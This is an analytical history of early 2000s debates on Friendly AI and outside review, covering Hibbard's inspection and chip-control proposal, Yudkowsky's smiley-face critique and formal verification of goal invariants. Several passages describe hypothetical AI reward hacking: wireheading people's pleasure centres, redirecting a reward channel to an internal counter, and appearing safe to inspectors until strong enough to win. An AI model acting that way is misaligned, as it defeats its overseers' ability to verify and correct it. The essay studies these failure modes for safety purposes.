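In January 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He added that he would be working for Goertzel that instant if he did not believe this. A few years later, the Singularity Institute made Goertzel its director of research.

By Goertzel's own account, the appointment was tied to funding, so it need not mean that the Institute had reversed its position or that anybody had examined Novamente and found it safe. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay against the view that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would probably end the human race, Goertzel (2010) recalled that the Institute and his company had together provided the first money for OpenCog in 2008. OpenCog was an open-source project built on code from Novamente. He took the title while the Institute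 was helping to pay for OpenCog, and directed no other research there. After the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

So the Institute had helped to fund a descendant of the project that its own research fellow said would kill everyone if it succeeded. Goertzel's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page described him as "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division". This could also have easily misled outsiders into thinking that he supervised the work on Friendly AI, or that the Institute approved of his designs.

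In 2010, people who followed the Institute's work began asking about this online. One of them quoted the warning from 2005 and asked how the debate had ended. Goertzel had also been helping his friend Hugo de Garis to build an AI at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant. Someone asked how the Institute could persuade anybody to give up building general AI while its own research director was helping to build one. Others suspected that the Institute had appointed him for his doctorate and reputation. Someone writing for the Institute had listed the appointment among several attempts to look more credible, and complained that none had changed anything.

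Yudkowsky answered briefly that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When a reader asked whether the Chinese money had changed his mind, he replied that de Garis was about a hundred times more harmless than Goertzel. Another reader asked how much of Goertzel's harmlessness came from sane thinking about the risks and how much from an inability to succeed, and Yudkowsky said it came entirely from the inability. He may have judged Goertzel's prospects correctly, since Novamente had been short of money for years. But his answer was a forecast that the project would fail, and if OpenCog had started to work, the warning from 2005 would still have needed an answer.

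## Bill Hibbard's demand for government inspection, 2003 to 2006

Goertzel and Yudkowsky could each predict disaster from the other's project, but neither had the power to delay it. Bill Hibbard wanted the government to have that power. He ran a university project on machine intelligence that drew on brain research and computer science. The project's page on the website of the university's Space Science and Engineering Center includes a call for "collective, democratic control" of the technology. In May 2003 he called for a government agency that would monitor AI projects and enforce rules on them. In 2006 Yudkowsky publicly examined Hibbard's own AI design, and Hibbard thought the examination was unfair.

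### The brightest researchers

In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* of 9 May, Hibbard (2003) attacked two sentences in *Creating Friendly AI*. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that the force already tending to make AIs Friendly was that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were "most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI". In the second, he predicted that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, the rules would be "completely unworkable". Hibbard answered that history teaches "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals".

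This answer slightly misses Yudkowsky's point, which was more about the researchers' ability than their intentions. Yudkowsky had supplied a better objection himself a few pages earlier in the treatise. He expected faster computers to make AI easier to build, until any good hacker could do it, but not to make Friendliness any easier. By his own account, then, less bright people would eventually be able to build an AI, and the brightness of the researchers would no longer protect everyone else.

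Hibbard's main argument was that corporations and governments, rather than researchers, would choose the values of the most powerful AIs. He thought individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would mean well. But wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or read it in the journals, and a government might seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would build AIs to value profit, and governments would build them to value political and military power. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force these organisations to protect everybody else.

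He also complained that the Institute's guidelines depended on undefined words. An AI was to learn its supergoal by judging what was "valid", "good" or "mistaken" and by consulting its "programmers' intentions", but the guidelines left the programmers or the AI to decide what those words meant. The treatise's full definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most of humanity well enough to separate what people share from what is personal to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until the AI became one, the programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. A company could therefore follow every guideline and still build an AI that served the company. An inspector could not have held a project to the guidelines, because the project could define their terms itself.

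Yudkowsky had considered inspectors in the treatise. He granted that a review board could do some good even if it understood Friendly AI less well than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project understood it even less. But he expected the board to impose bad ideas on the better projects too. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" restraint on the AI, and people who thought that way would see his best safeguards, such as the AI's ability to revise its own goals, as loopholes. He asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of AI should be able to solve the problem of Friendliness. However, a reviewer only has to find a mistake in someone else's solution, which is often easier than solving the problem.

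Yudkowsky's remarks on what an inspector could verify are more persuasive. An inspector could check, with some difficulty, that an AI treated its goals as uncertain estimates, but could not easily check whether the programmers had been rationalising when they told the AI what was right. Yudkowsky compared this with a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into neatly separated parts. Someone who did not understand the idea would produce code "that looks modular, but probably isn't". He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge a project's progress for themselves, though a project can ignore such open criticism.

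### Accidents and six assumptions

Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. People who believed that AIs simply do as they're told would quarrel over who should give the orders. In his view they were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because none of them knew how to make an AI hold the values they were fighting for. Anyone who did know, he argued, could just as well give it values that represented all of humanity. He found it hard to believe that a person able to learn how to do this would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power.

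He gave no evidence that skill and decency go together, and plenty of skilled people have worked for selfish employers. He was probably right to worry more about accidents than about bad intentions, but preventing accidents is also the usual reason for having inspectors, as it is with bridges.

Yudkowsky's stronger claim was that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researcher understood the subject well enough "to have written the same guidelines from scratch". He thought it was hopeless to force Friendliness on a builder who opposed it, since he would be astonished if he could get even willing people to understand it. By this standard his own project was not yet safe either. He told Hibbard that the treatise was "confessedly incomplete", and agreed that his lack of a full specification was alarming. An official might still find out whether a researcher could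 explain his design, and refuse permission if he could not, even though a rule that says "be wise" would be useless.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard responded to each on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Understanding long-term effects is a key part of intelligence. |
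| 2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but nobody has kept important algorithms secret for long. |
| 3. There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's machines improve at about the same rate. | He asked where this had come from. His book discussed how to train young AIs and how AIs would evolve. |
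| 4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions that people can understand. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| 5. Government workers can look at a design and tell what the AI's morality does and whether it is safe. | Government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. Regulating AI won't be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it. |
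| 6. Officials can understand certain variables in a design that matter to society. The public and the builders disagree about them, and this conflict matters more than the builders' greater competence. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

The fifth assumption matters most for review, because an inspector who can't tell a safe design from an unsafe one is no use. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power helps him less than he thought, because inspectors know much about how reactors fail, partly because reactors have failed, whereas nobody had seen a superintelligence go wrong. The fourth assumption raises the same difficulty for the designer. If there is no reliable solution that people can understand, an inspector has nothing to compare a design with. But then the designer can't know that the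 design is safe either, which is a better argument against running it than against inspecting it.

Inspectors also need to find the project and have enough time to examine it, which depends on the second and third assumptions. If an AI's power depends mostly on its computers, dangerous projects will be large and easy to spot. If a single program can get far ahead of all the others, inspectors have to come before it starts. The sixth assumption determines what they should look for. If builders and the public want different things, someone must examine the values the builders have chosen. If everyone wants the same thing and the only danger is a mistake, a purely technical review would be enough. The first assumption has little to do with review.

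Hibbard also wanted the teachers of young AIs to be well-adjusted, to work under public monitoring, and to pass the kind of screening given to people who control major weapons. Like Lorrey's vetting of candidates for uploading, these measures would identify some people of bad character but would not catch honest mistakes.

### How much time there would be

Durant Schoon, another member of SL4, defended the Institute on 14 May. He repeated Yudkowsky's case for an AI that understands the reasons for its values, and added that if it improved too fast for anyone to control, "no regulatory guidelines" could help. He also expected Yudkowsky to explain his safeguards in sufficient detail before anyone wrote any code. Schoon thought nobody should try to build a mind without a way to make it good at choosing values, but he did not suggest that anyone other than the builders should decide whether they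 had found one.

On 23 May, Goertzel identified takeoff speed as the central issue, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply. Some people thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely, resulting from a radical insight in AI design followed by lucky self-improvement. Others expected a soft takeoff, in which case government regulation and "careful peer review" might be relevant. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for the soft case, while much of what the Institute wrote applied to the hard one. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

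In a soft takeoff, reviewers could catch problems in a later version that they had missed in an earlier one, but a hard takeoff would leave no time for this. The speed of takeoff affects only reviews done after the machine has started, so a panel could still spend five years reading the design before anyone ran it. That first review is more valuable in a hard takeoff, because there won't be another.

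Hibbard accepted that machine intelligence would eventually rise very fast, but he thought the first intelligent machines were probably decades away and expected years or decades more to pass before that rise. He argued that nobody had made real progress on connecting symbols to experience, and that a program cannot reason intelligently about horses if it has never seen, heard or smelled one. Even a superintelligent machine, he thought, would need long experience to learn good judgement. He therefore considered regulation of current research "counter-productive", and he expected no serious political demand for it until machines startled people with their intelligence. If takeoff was as sudden as Yudkowsky predicted, the inspection agency would not exist when it was needed. Hibbard acknowledged this, writing that if events moved too quickly for the government to react, nobody need worry about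 regulation, because it would come too late.

In the same message, Hibbard considered three policies. He argued that prohibiting AI was impossible because people would want its benefits and somebody would build it anyway. Leaving it unregulated, he thought, would be politically impossible once the public became frightened, and would almost certainly be unsafe. He called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives and discussed the objections to it.

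The first objection was that officials were too stupid to understand the designs. Hibbard replied that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been government employees. He also argued that regulators would understand the designs because "the burden will be on the designers to satisfy regulators". If one clever designer refused to cooperate, he argued, another just as clever would agree to.

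The best part of Hibbard's case is that it puts the burden of proof on the designer. An obscure design is stopped until the designer explains it, whereas it would get through if the inspector had to show what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky had sent critics to a book-length treatise, and under Hibbard's rule he would have had to make a shorter and clearer case or wait. Even under this rule, a designer can sincerely give a clear explanation that is wrong, and an inspector who knows less than he does may accept it.

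Hibbard considered the objection that rules would only slow down the projects that obeyed them. He replied that the other projects would have to hide their computers, designers and network connections, while a government project could have enormous resources. He compared the American defence budget of $0.4 trillion with global spending on information technology of $3 trillion, and could easily imagine a federal project on that scale. Leitl had made much the same point about concealment a year earlier. Both versions fail if a seed AI can run on a few ordinary computers. A government project with that much money might also hurry, and its inspectors would work for the same government as its builders.

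Hibbard called unregulated foreign projects "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the remaining dictatorships would gradually disappear and that democracies would learn to work together and, being richer, build a safe AI first. This is the weakest of his replies because it replaces inspection with a race, which was more or less Yudkowsky's own plan.

Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0" but did not show how he derived the figure. For machines too complicated for any official to understand, he suggested that one safe AI might check the design of another that had been designed independently. This would be real peer review, but someone would first have to establish that the first two AIs were safe.

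### The regulation that Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky challenged people who wanted regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no one had yet succeeded. Hibbard took up the challenge on 29 May. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve on his draft.

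The rule covered any artifact that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning that its responses changed over time. Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, the thing it learns to bring about. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the machine's reward. Hibbard guessed that *N* might be 10^15. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in places like a supercomputer centre whose machine ran at 4 × 10^13 operations per second, one twenty-fifth of that limit. Harmless programs above the limit could get exemptions after inspectors had seen what they were for.

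He proposed two ways to enforce it. Under the stricter, only a government project could build large learning machines, perhaps with several competing designs. Under the looser, the government could also license outside projects, which would have inspectors "embedded in their design teams". The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both cases, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

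To catch illegal projects, Hibbard wanted to build a detector into every chip above a certain power. If somebody connected enough of these chips to work on one problem, the chips would stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. He set the chip limit at *N* divided by 1,000 or 10,000, which was 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second with his guess of 10^15 for *N*. An owner could freely use up to 999 chips at the higher limit, and the thousandth would bring the total to *N*. The police would also recruit informers, since ambitious projects employ a lot of people, and those people take bribes and quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of such machines and set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

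Hibbard's proposal clearly amounted to independent review, since the state would choose the inspectors, who would work in the designers' offices and could withhold a certificate. They could have stopped a project for departing from the happiness rule, but the draft gave them no explicit power to stop a dangerous project that obeyed it.

The number was also unreliable. Hibbard imagined that Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of *N*, in which case it could have run on a single legal chip. Hardware has since overtaken the limit too. A single chip of the kind AI companies now buy by the thousand can perform about 10^15 simple operations per second. Hibbard did say that no plan could meet every contingency and that the strategy would have to adapt.

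Yudkowsky attacked the rule in a reply that Hibbard quoted the next day. He argued that an AI could satisfy it with a drug that made people euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" wearing happy expressions. The AI would seem to work perfectly as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Inspectors who examined it at that stage would therefore see nothing wrong.

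Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world rather than chase immediate signals. In that model, happiness would be associated with family life, freedom, friends and useful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He also argued that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any value defined by things a machine can observe, and that the Institute had therefore resorted to undefined words, which gave a loophole to anyone who wanted one.

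Each man had found a real fault in the other's standard, since a precise rule can still be wrong and a vague one allows anything. But the inspectors and chip controls did not depend on Hibbard's rule, and a government could have used them to enforce a different one. Yudkowsky had challenged everyone to name a useful regulation, yet he suggested one himself. He wrote that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture because it was "invariably fatal".

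Yudkowsky did not trust legislators with the choice. Congress, he wrote, "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In a note added to his critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and compared it with the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Neither man's distrust of one body was a reason to trust the other to choose well.

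### A question for the Singularity Summit

Two and a half years later, Hibbard (2005) returned to the Institute's work in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. The Institute's newer proposal was for an AI to work out what humanity would want if it knew more. Hibbard called this an improvement on the guidelines because it no longer relied on "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but he kept his other objections. He thought Google, IBM or the Defense Department was far more likely than the Institute to build the first true AI. To support his prediction that the government would take over any success, he cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the authorities threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

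Hibbard also objected that the plan's main safety feature would bind only the Institute. The AI was supposed to stop without creating a superintelligence if it failed to find a coherent wish that humanity shared. Hibbard thought this failure likely, because a prediction yields many possible futures and people might want different things in each. If the AI stopped, everyone else could still carry on with worse designs, and Yudkowsky had advised his readers not to fight over the politics.

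Hibbard noticed that Yudkowsky mocked the idea of basing an AI's values on human expressions, yet expected the Institute's own AI to recognise human screams. He fairly objected that Yudkowsky never explained how it would do what other systems could not. His argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem was weaker. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Hibbard thought this cast doubt on the Institute's planned proof of stable goals. But the theorem does not show that a particular statement about a particular program is unprovable, and a designer can choose a program that suits the proof. Hibbard also pointed out, more convincingly, that the Institute had published no details of the plan, so nobody could review it.

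Hibbard also made the political argument in a review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us", and Hibbard asked "which of us?" He wrote that people also build and control nuclear bombs, and that no democracy leaves those to their builders. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (May 2006), Hibbard complained that a forthcoming conference had no speaker who would argue for regulating intelligent machines. After a reader suggested that he submit questions, he sent in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). He asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its friendly design "other than through government action".

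This question is hard for anyone who opposes inspection and believes that a single bad project could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's published answer was that the Institute would try to persuade other projects to adopt its theory while working quickly on its own project. Neither persuasion nor speed would stop a project that remained unconvinced and was ahead of the Institute.

### Hibbard's own design under examination

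The following month, Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing, so that readers could report gross mistakes. As an example of how a well-meant design could fail, he quoted a 2001 article by Hibbard.

In his article, Hibbard proposed giving machines "unconditional love for all humans" in place of laws to restrain them. Researchers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into a more intelligent machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. The more intelligent machine would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities.

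Yudkowsky compared this with a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well, but they then discovered that the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He asked whether a superintelligence trained on smiling people might similarly fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

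Hibbard protested on 5 June that he had never proposed to use the Army's kind of network. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy would recognise people better than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled" by a smiley face. He added that he had revised the idea in 2004, so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looked like, guided by agreement from the people it currently recognised. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason", because the example required a machine that could rule the galaxy but couldn't tell a drawing from a face.

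Yudkowsky gave his best answer on 12 June, when he distinguished telling two things apart from sorting them as somebody wants. Any program can tell a smile from a smiley, since the two images differ. Whether it puts them in the same category depends on what it has learned, and the examples may not determine that. He imagined training an AI on 15 examples, with three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". "Human smiles" fits all 15, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The trained AI then encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. The first rule marks two of them plus, and the second marks five. More intelligence would not help the AI choose the right rule, because it has made no mistake about the examples. Yudkowsky had written six days earlier, "The AI *is* the code," meaning that nobody gives the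 AI its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

An inspector who tested this AI on more dogs and smiles would pass it under either rule. To find the fault, he would have to think of showing it a smiley and everything else its designer had left out. Yudkowsky explained that experience would not correct the error either, because a young AI cannot cover the galaxy with smileys, so nobody tells it not to. Once it can, people's frowns count for little against the enormous number of tiny smiles.

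A machine can understand a distinction and attach no importance to it, so the charge of contradiction fails. But Yudkowsky had shown only that the machine might learn the wrong rule, not that it would. Hibbard replied that people agree about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to sort things as they do. Modern AI systems can easily tell a person from a cartoon, so he was right that machines could learn the category. Yudkowsky objected that a machine built to the revised design might accept tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as readily as human agreement. Hibbard never explained what would make the machine pursue agreement itself rather than the signals it used to measure agreement.

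Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his proposal, which he described in a message of 7 June. The machine would recognise human emotions as well as any person, keep relearning them, and model what produced lasting happiness in each individual. It would average happiness across people, so that it gained nothing by changing their number. It would also give extra weight to misery and count the dead as maximally unhappy. Without this last provision, the machine could raise the average by killing unhappy people. In an invented example, three people score 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6. If the machine kills the unhappy one and leaves him out, the average rises to 8. If it has to count him as 0, the average falls to 5.3, so it has a reason to help him instead.

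Robin Lee Powell, a member of SL4, found a way round all of these provisions. The machine could locate people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that it should aim at long-term satisfaction with life, which most people would not see in somebody permanently drugged. Powell answered that switching on the "satisfaction centers" would serve just as well. He said he would not do this to people himself because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what made them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. That would cover people who object beforehand, but not obviously people the machine has already altered so that they no longer object. Yudkowsky called the improvements "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and declined to go through them.

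Hibbard also insisted that Yudkowsky prove, without assuming a particular algorithm, that machines which learn from reward could become intelligent but must turn out unfriendly. Three years earlier, Hibbard had wanted designers to carry the burden of proof, but now that he was the designer, he wanted his critic to carry it. This is partly excusable, because he was asking for fair treatment in a book, not for permission to build anything. Still, an inspector under his own regulation could have asked how the machine would treat a smiley, and the answer that it would be too intelligent to make that mistake should not have been enough for certification.

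Yudkowsky singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published. The book's editors wanted Yudkowsky to quote specific people, but most researchers who had made similar mistakes had made them in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a journal article. So he read Hibbard's book online, then searched Hibbard's articles for the same idea in a peer-reviewed AI journal. The article he found was in *Computer Graphics*, whose reviewers may well have known more about graphics than about a superintelligence that wanted to see smiling faces. Criticizing only formally published work is reasonable scholarship, but it means that designers who keep their theories to themselves escape this kind of criticism.

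Yudkowsky treated Hibbard fairly in other respects. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal, which appears in the published chapter, and asked the lists whether quoting the old article was fair. He said he would have to accept the same treatment for *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now considered a legitimate example of what not to do. He could not offhand think of a positive proposal in it that he still considered correct. Hibbard accepted the footnote but continued to object to the example. In a later post, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky returned to the dispute and remarked that Hibbard illustrated the absence of any professional certification, though Hibbard himself had proposed something close to certification by inspectors in 2003.

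By June 2006 Hibbard had repudiated the hard-wired recognition of happiness and written that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 article. Yet his draft regulation would have required every powerful learning machine to start with a value produced in much the same way. If Congress had passed it in 2003, he would have had grounds to ask for an amendment the following year, but the amendment would have come too late if a machine that complied with the law had already taken off.

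## Could one architect or a formal proof replace outside reviewers? SL4 in 2005

Hibbard wanted inspectors to work alongside an AI's designers, who would have to convince them that the machine was safe. This assumes that the designers can explain what they are building. In September 2005, Michael Wilson argued that a general AI might be too hard to explain even to the people helping to build it. Wilson was a programmer in Britain, and the encyclopedia entry *Yudkowsky* (2005) lists him among the Singularity Institute's researchers. Later that month, and again in October, he defended designs that would allow a mathematical proof that the AI's goals stayed within set bounds. Other people could check such a proof without having to trust the architect.

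### One mad genius

In *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* (2005), Justin Corwin copied Wilson's remarks to SL4 from a list called seedaiwannabees and added his own reply. Wilson favoured a single theorist, provided he studied "the past failures of geniuses and fools alike", and doubted that a large team would add much. An engineer he respected had told him that really innovative software almost always came from "a single mad genius", and Wilson would not have been surprised if the first general AI did too. Other people might write code to the architect's instructions and design the supporting systems.

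In most large programs, a programmer needs to know what the other parts take in and give out, but not how they work inside. Wilson thought that a general AI "just doesn't modularise well" in this way. He had tried designing one with other people and found that collaboration didn't work for anything nontrivial, at least while the field was so young.

Corwin, whose signature linked to another AI project, thought the lone inventor was an attractive idea with no evidence behind it. He could not think of anyone who had produced both an innovative theory and the complex final design of some important part of the modern world. He wrote that the parts of a program often interact in ways its designer did not expect, even when one person designed the whole program.

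He offered Google as an example, admitting that he had picked a favourable one. Two graduate students had the simple idea behind it, but other people designed the computer cluster it ran on, the file system that held its database, and MapReduce, which divided large jobs among the machines. The founders may have seen the need for these systems and even specified them, but the systems determined how fast Google could grow and what it could offer in ways the founders had not planned.

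The example does not quite answer Wilson's argument. A programmer at Google could use MapReduce without knowing how it worked, which is the kind of division Wilson thought a general AI would not allow. Corwin made a stronger argument when he wrote that one person is "simply too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks". However the design is divided, people get stuck, run out of ideas, or drift towards problems they find more interesting. Corwin wanted several people to do significant work on the core, though he did not think it needed a whole research centre.

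The two men were arguing about how to staff a project, but their argument also bears on outside review. An architect who cannot explain his design to a colleague with months to learn it is unlikely to be able to explain it to an inspector. A panel can divide up a design of 20 parts if each part can be understood separately. But if every part depends on all the others, the panel must also consider 190 pairs and any larger combinations.

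Wilson had been trying to invent a design with other people, so his experience may not apply to a finished one. A mathematician can work alone for years on a proof that others then check in a few months. But if the finished design is still too hard to explain, only the architect can vouch for it, even though review is meant to catch the architect's mistakes. Corwin's larger team would help, but its members would still work for the project and might all come to believe the same theory.

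### From "I say so" to a proof

The day after Corwin's message, Goertzel (2005), in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, described a programming tool that accepted three kinds of evidence for a claim about a program: an informal assertion, which he glossed as "I say so", a set of tests, or a formal proof. Most of the evidence presented on the lists about the safety of seed AI had been informal assertion.

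Tests try some of the situations a program may meet, while a proof can cover all of them. Suppose a hospital has a pump that gives a patient painkiller on request, and the doctor wants no more than 10 ml an hour. A programmer could verify the pump's program in four steps:

1. He writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. He decides that the total given since the clock last struck the hour must never exceed 10 ml.
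2. He describes the program mathematically. This model keeps track of one number, *t*, the total so far. When the patient requests a dose *d*, the pump gives it if *t* + *d* is at most 10, and otherwise gives nothing. When the clock strikes, *t* goes back to 0.
3. He proves that the model meets the specification. At the start, *t* is 0. If *t* is at most 10 before a request, it is at most 10 afterwards, because the pump either gives nothing or has just checked the new total. So *t* never exceeds 10, however many requests arrive.
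4. Other people check the proof line by line, or run it through a proof-checking program.

The proof is correct, but the pump can still give 20 ml in two minutes if the patient requests 10 ml at 1:59 and another 10 ml at 2:00, just after the count resets. The doctor wanted a limit on any sixty-minute period, but the programmer specified a limit for each clock hour. Rechecking the proof will not reveal this mistake, but a nurse who can't follow the mathematics might see it at once if somebody asked her to read the specification.

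A proof therefore replaces only part of the designer's word.

| What the designer says | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- |
| The program meets its specification. | Check the proof. |
| The model matches the real program and the machine. | Compare them and test the machine, since a valve may stick open. |
| The program about to run is the one in the proof. | Inspect it before launch, if the designer allows this. |
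| The specification says what people want. | Read it and look for cases it gets wrong. |

Goertzel thought people could begin building an AI with only an informal theory of its morality, but he wrote that this kind of verification seemed to be a prerequisite for a safe AI. Without it, a bug could stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. But the technique was far from being able to verify a mind. In July 2005, *Verified software* (Hoare and Misra 2005) reported that people had used it by hand on "simple programs of moderate size", and proposed an international project to automate it. Even a program that has passed may contain a mistake. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby 2009) took up the idea that software is "possibly perfect" and that engineers should ask how probable its perfection is.

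### A rule that survives every rewrite

In the pump, "*t* is at most 10" is an *invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and nothing the program does can make it false. Yudkowsky wanted an invariant for a seed AI, and in the January 2005 message in which he derived a disaster from AIXI, he defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant that one can prove a self-improving AI obeys. Each rewrite of the AI's code would be like a request to the pump. If the AI could prove that every new version kept the invariant, small errors would not build up in the way Goertzel feared. Yudkowsky also wanted to allow for faulty chips by requiring that a single wrong bit not destroy the system.

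On 20 September, Wilson explained that the Institute thought it needed to predict only that the AI's goals would stay within a certain region, not what the AI would think or do. He wanted a proof because people who are confident that something will work, but have no technical argument for it, are usually wrong. This is a good reason to distrust any designer's assurance, including the Institute's.

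His method was to build the AI from components that each reasoned by the rules of probability, and to restrict how they could interact so that any combination of them would follow the same rules. Two weeks earlier, he had said that a general AI does not divide into modules. The two positions seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the AI's thinking might make sense only as a whole while a reviewer could still check the restrictions on its goals one component at a time. If so, a proof would help with the designs that are hardest to explain.

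Wilson thought verification was probably possible for an AI with unlimited computing power, but did not know whether it was possible for one that could run on a real computer. He was working on that question and knew of nobody else who was. The restrictions ruled out or hampered most of the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms and some neural networks. He believed he had found replacements, but called this "a personal opinion at this time". If verification turned out to be impossible, he would accept the best methods available, even without a guarantee, or perhaps try to enhance human intelligence first.

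Yudkowsky knew that a proof could be correct but useless. He imagined a version of AIXI with a theorem showing that it would always maximise its "reward channel". Its makers would take that term to mean a big green button, but the AI might make it refer to a counter inside itself, which it could increase whenever it liked. The counter would still fit the formal definition. The AI would obey the theorem, he wrote, "but you would have proved something unhelpful".

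He did not want to launch an AI on the "uncomputed hope that my keystrokes match my dreams". As in his treatise, he wanted the AI to check the invariant against its programmers' intentions, though he was still working out how. He suggested that the AI might confirm this match with, for example, 90% probability and the rest of its design with near certainty. The whole design could then be at most about 90% likely to be safe, because even a flawless proof would not make the AI safe if it proved the wrong statement. The last item on his list of unsolved problems was "Intend something good".

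Wilson similarly distinguished the *structure* of Friendliness, which keeps an AI to a given goal, from its *content*, the goal itself. He supported Yudkowsky's work on structure but was "quite skeptical" of his ideas about content. So even allies who agreed on how to prove something could disagree about what to prove. Mathematicians can review the structure, but they have no special authority over the content, and the people who will have to live with the AI have a claim to be heard.

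Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, feared that even mathematicians might accept a safety proof that was wrong or that relied on a wrong formal definition of safety. He raised this in a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *At what level of talent do you think an attempt to build an FAI would start to do more (expected) good than harm?*. Cryptographers still made both mistakes after decades of research into how to prove that a code is secure. They had at least been able to publish, find the error and try again, but Dai did not expect AI designers to have decades for that.

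The idea of relying on formal proof has since come back. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling, and expect AI itself to make it feasible. Willison (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, reports Martin Kleppmann's argument that programs written by language models need more verification and that the models make verification tools easier to use. Easier proofs would remove one of the main obstacles Wilson faced. But Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to satisfy "human-specified requirements", and people can still specify the wrong requirements.

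### "Proofs are for mathematicians"

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist on SL4, thought the Institute was asking for something impossible. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) describes how systems made of many simple parts that adapt to one another often show regular behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a few lines but produce shapes that travel across the grid and others that repeatedly emit new ones. Loosemore argued that nobody would ever find a formula that turned the rules into a list of all these shapes.

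He thought that a working general AI would almost certainly be a system of this kind. Its designer might know exactly how each part reasoned and still not know how the whole would behave until it had developed in a real environment. He therefore considered an absolute guarantee of Friendliness impossible, though he allowed that there might be other "indications" of it. The next day, Loosemore asked the other side to stop sending proofs about their core ideas and show him a complete system that learned new concepts and worked.

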